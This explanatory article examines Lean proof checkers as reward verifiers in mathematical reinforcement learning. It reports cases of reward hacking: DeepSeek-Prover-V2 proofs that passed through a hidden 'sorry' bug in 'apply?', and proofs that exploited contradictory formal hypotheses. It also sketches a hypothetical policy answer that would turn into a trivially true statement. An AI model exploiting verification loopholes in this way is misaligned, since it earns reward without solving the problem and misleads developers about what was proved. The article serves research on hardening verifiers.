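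## Proof checkers as the limiting case of hardening

The strictest way to harden a mathematics checker is to stop comparing answers and require a formal proof that a program checks step by step. Invalid steps are very hard to get past such a program. But a policy can still earn reward through flaws in the software around it, or because the formal statement doesn't match the original problem.

### How Lean accepts a proof

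Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. The user writes the hypotheses and the conclusion in formal notation, followed by a proof made of commands called tactics, which might simplify an equation or start an induction. Lean expands these commands into a fully detailed proof and sends it to a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, earlier theorems or declared axioms.

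The kernel only checks a proof it is given, so it doesn't have to decide whether two expressions are equal, which no program can do in every case.

The software around the kernel is much larger. It parses the text, runs the tactics, reports errors and keeps track of gaps. A user can fill a gap with the word "sorry", and Lean then warns that the theorem is unfinished. A training program has to interpret these messages before it assigns a reward.

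A false positive can therefore come from the kernel, the surrounding software or the translation of the problem into Lean. A kernel bug would be the most serious, because a false theorem could pass even if everything else worked. However, the failures that Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* all come from the surrounding software or the translation.

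### Proofs that the kernel never saw

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, is the clearest case of a trained prover benefiting from a software flaw. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of its claimed proofs depended on a bug in Lean. They print two of them, both written by the 7-billion-parameter version for Putnam competition problems.

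One problem concerns an *n* × *n* matrix with entries of 1 or −1 and mutually orthogonal rows. The task is to show that if *a* rows and *b* columns meet only in 1s, then *ab* is at most *n*. The model's proof rewrites this inequality in terms of cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, and then calls "apply?", a command meant to suggest a next step. The proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal, and the claim is false without it.

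In Lean 4.9.0, "apply?" could fill a gap with a hidden "sorry" without reporting an error. Lean would normally have warned about the gap when it finished processing the theorem. But the detour through cardinals also caused a mismatch between the levels that Lean uses to classify types, so Lean stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel. It reported no errors, so the proof appeared to pass. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

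*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a similar proof by the same model, for a 1997 Putnam problem. The proof looks like an ordinary induction, but it uses "apply?" when standard tactics fail to prove the inductive step. The paper calls this a potential exploit and notes that DeepSeek's own paper documents the bug.

These examples confirm that a trained prover wrote proofs that passed only because of a software flaw. They don't show how often such proofs earned a reward during training, or whether those rewards made them more common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", which goes well beyond the evidence from a few proofs.

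The flaw is still worrying because the trick isn't limited to one problem. Many statements about whole numbers can be rewritten in terms of cardinals, and since the kernel never checks the result, the trick should work on false statements too. In that respect, it resembles the single colon that fooled some language-model judges more than it resembles an answer that is off by one.

Other settings can also let unproved theorems through:

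- A problem file may contain an axiom that asserts the result, and a prover can simply cite it. A benchmark theorem whose proof is "sorry" creates the same opening, because Lean adds the theorem to the facts available to later code.
- The tactic "native_decide" settles a claim by compiling and running a program, so the result depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Bugs in this process have produced proofs of "False", from which any statement follows.

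Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version of Lean, listing the axioms behind every proof and applying the strictest available checks to training rewards. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a less strict check in LeanTrail, a tool that compares Lean projects with the papers they formalise. The tool's proof audit looks only for "sorry", so it would count a proof as complete even if the proof relied on an axiom declared in the project.

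### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even if Lean works perfectly, the formal statement can be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The original problem, shortlisted for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite periodic word made of the letters a and b, with minimal period N greater than 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that at least n finite words can be extended by either letter at either end and still appear in the infinite word.

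The formal version defined N as the minimal period by requiring that no smaller whole number be a period. But whole numbers in Lean include 0, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. The hypothesis was therefore false for every word.

Any conclusion follows from a false hypothesis, so a model proved the theorem in a few lines by pointing out the contradiction, without any combinatorics. The kernel correctly accepted this proof, because the theorem as written was true. Requiring the smaller period to be positive fixes the statement.

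Other translation errors make the correct answer impossible to prove. In another of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the smallest whole number n such that 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. The Lean version uses whole-number division, which discards remainders, so 1/2 becomes 0 and n/9 stays 0 until n reaches 9. Lean can then prove that the answer is 9 but not that it is 5. Using this translation to check answers during training would have the same effect as a wrong reference label.

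### How many formal statements are flawed?

To look for such errors, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that check Lean statements for contradictory hypotheses, counterexamples and operations that behave unexpectedly in Lean. For instance, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 is 0. They ran the programs on five benchmarks, and the table gives one release of each.

| Benchmark | Statements | Findings | Mechanically proven |
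|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (v2c) | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Across 13 releases, the programs produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of them were mechanically proven. Most findings are warnings, for example that a denominator might be zero. The totals are not error rates, because several releases contain versions of the same problems and one statement can produce several findings.

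Even the 398 include 199 axioms in ProverBench, which can let a prover skip the work but aren't necessarily false. FormalMath is a better guide to how common serious errors are. Its 141 proven findings affect at most 2.5% of its statements, though the programs can't detect a statement that makes sense but describes a different problem from the intended one.

Language models can look for those mismatches, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems chosen because their errors were known, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct.

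The effect on training depends on the type of flaw. An unprovable statement only wastes computation, because every attempt fails. Two provers had proved none of 20 such statements. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired them, one prover proved three and the other proved two. A statement with contradictory hypotheses is worse, because the policy earns reward for finding the contradiction instead of solving the problem.

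A stronger prover may be better at finding these openings. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős because that version was weaker than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the error before then. Such a proof can also help developers correct the formal statement, if someone reads what the prover has proved.

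### Proving answers instead of comparing them

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) use Lean to train policies on ordinary mathematics problems without reference answers. The policy writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. A 32-billion-parameter model makes up to eight attempts to translate the problem and this answer into Lean. A second model checks whether the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the translated statement. If a proof succeeds, every solution with that answer earns the reward.

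For example, one problem is to find the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) when x and y are positive and 3x + 4y < 72. If the policy's candidate is 1152, the Lean statement is that 1152 is the smallest number that no value of the expression exceeds, and the prover has to prove it.

On the training problems, the pipeline's precision was 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong even though its last stage is a formal proof. Its recall was 88.0%. A language-model judge had lower precision (75.9%) but higher recall (96.1%). Math-Verify's precision was above 99% on problems from the same source, but it had the reference answers.

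Chen and colleagues attribute the wrong acceptances mainly to the translation and the faithfulness check, and their other measurements support this. Increasing the number of proof attempts from 1 to 16 raised recall from about 30% to nearly 90%, while precision stayed around 85%. On a separate set of 500 problems, 12.3% of the translations that the second model approved were unfaithful.

They describe translation failures as conservative because an answer without a usable translation earns no proof-based reward. That is true of those failures, but an unfaithful translation that passes the check can lead to a reward for a wrong answer.

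The pipeline may also have accepted a larger share of wrong answers as training progressed. The candidate answer was correct for 50.9% of problems at the start and 67.9% at checkpoint 400, while the pipeline verified 53.0% and 70.7%. If precision was 84.5% at both points, the pipeline accepted about 17% of the wrong candidates at the start and 34% at checkpoint 400.

Part of this increase would occur even if the policy learned no new exploit, because training corrects mistakes that the pipeline rejects but not those it accepts. But the share of all problems with an accepted wrong answer would also have risen, from 8.2% to 11.0%. This estimate is fragile, since the share would not have risen if precision were slightly higher, at 88.4%.

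Whatever happened to those errors, they did little visible harm. Across nine benchmarks, three policies trained with the pipeline averaged within 0.4 points of policies trained on the correct answers. But 400 training steps at 1,024 responses each produce only about 410,000 responses, so the result is weak evidence about rare exploits.

When Chen and colleagues rewarded the most common answer even if no proof succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 43.9% to 34.2%, and the model solved none of the AIME problems. When no proof succeeds, their own method slightly penalises the most common answer and compares the remaining answers by popularity, which can still reward unverified answers. Suppose four of eight solutions give the most common answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third. If the most common answer is not proved, the paper's settings give the three solutions with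 the second answer an advantage of about 0.84, close to the 1.00 that a proved answer gets when half the group gives it.

### Smaller in one place, harder to inspect in another

Formal checking removes some exploits completely. If the policy has to prove a fixed, faithful statement and the surrounding software works, it earns no reward for submitting a lone brace or guessing the right answer, and rounding errors can't make a wrong answer pass. This protection holds no matter how many attempts the policy makes.

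Much of that protection disappears when the policy supplies only an answer and another model writes the proof, as in *JURY-RL*. A guessed answer earns the reward if it is correct. The policy could also answer "the maximum value of the expression", which might become a Lean statement that the maximum equals itself. The kernel would accept this, just as an answer checker may accept "37 × 43" when the question asks for that product. The faithfulness check might reject such a statement, but a language model performs that check and could be wrong. *JURY-RL* doesn't report any policy using this trick.

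The remaining exploits therefore lie mostly in the specification and the surrounding software, and the two need different repairs. Lean's developers could fix the "apply?" bug once for every theorem. Most faulty statements need correcting one by one, although a policy can usually exploit each only on its own problem. Repeated translation errors are more dangerous. If a translator regularly uses whole-number division where the problem means fractions, a policy could learn which wrong answers pass on many problems.

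Formal checking also restricts which problems developers can use. Chen and colleagues' translator produced usable Lean statements for 97.1% of miniF2F problems but only 66.7% of the 2025 AIME problems. All AIME answers are whole numbers, so exact comparison with a reference answer would work for all of them. The pipeline at first added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, though reusing saved results later reduced the delay.

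For problems with reliable whole-number answers, exact comparison is therefore faster than a proof checker and covers more problems. A proof checker is more useful when no reference answer exists, or when developers want to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. In the second case, the policy would have to write the proof itself.
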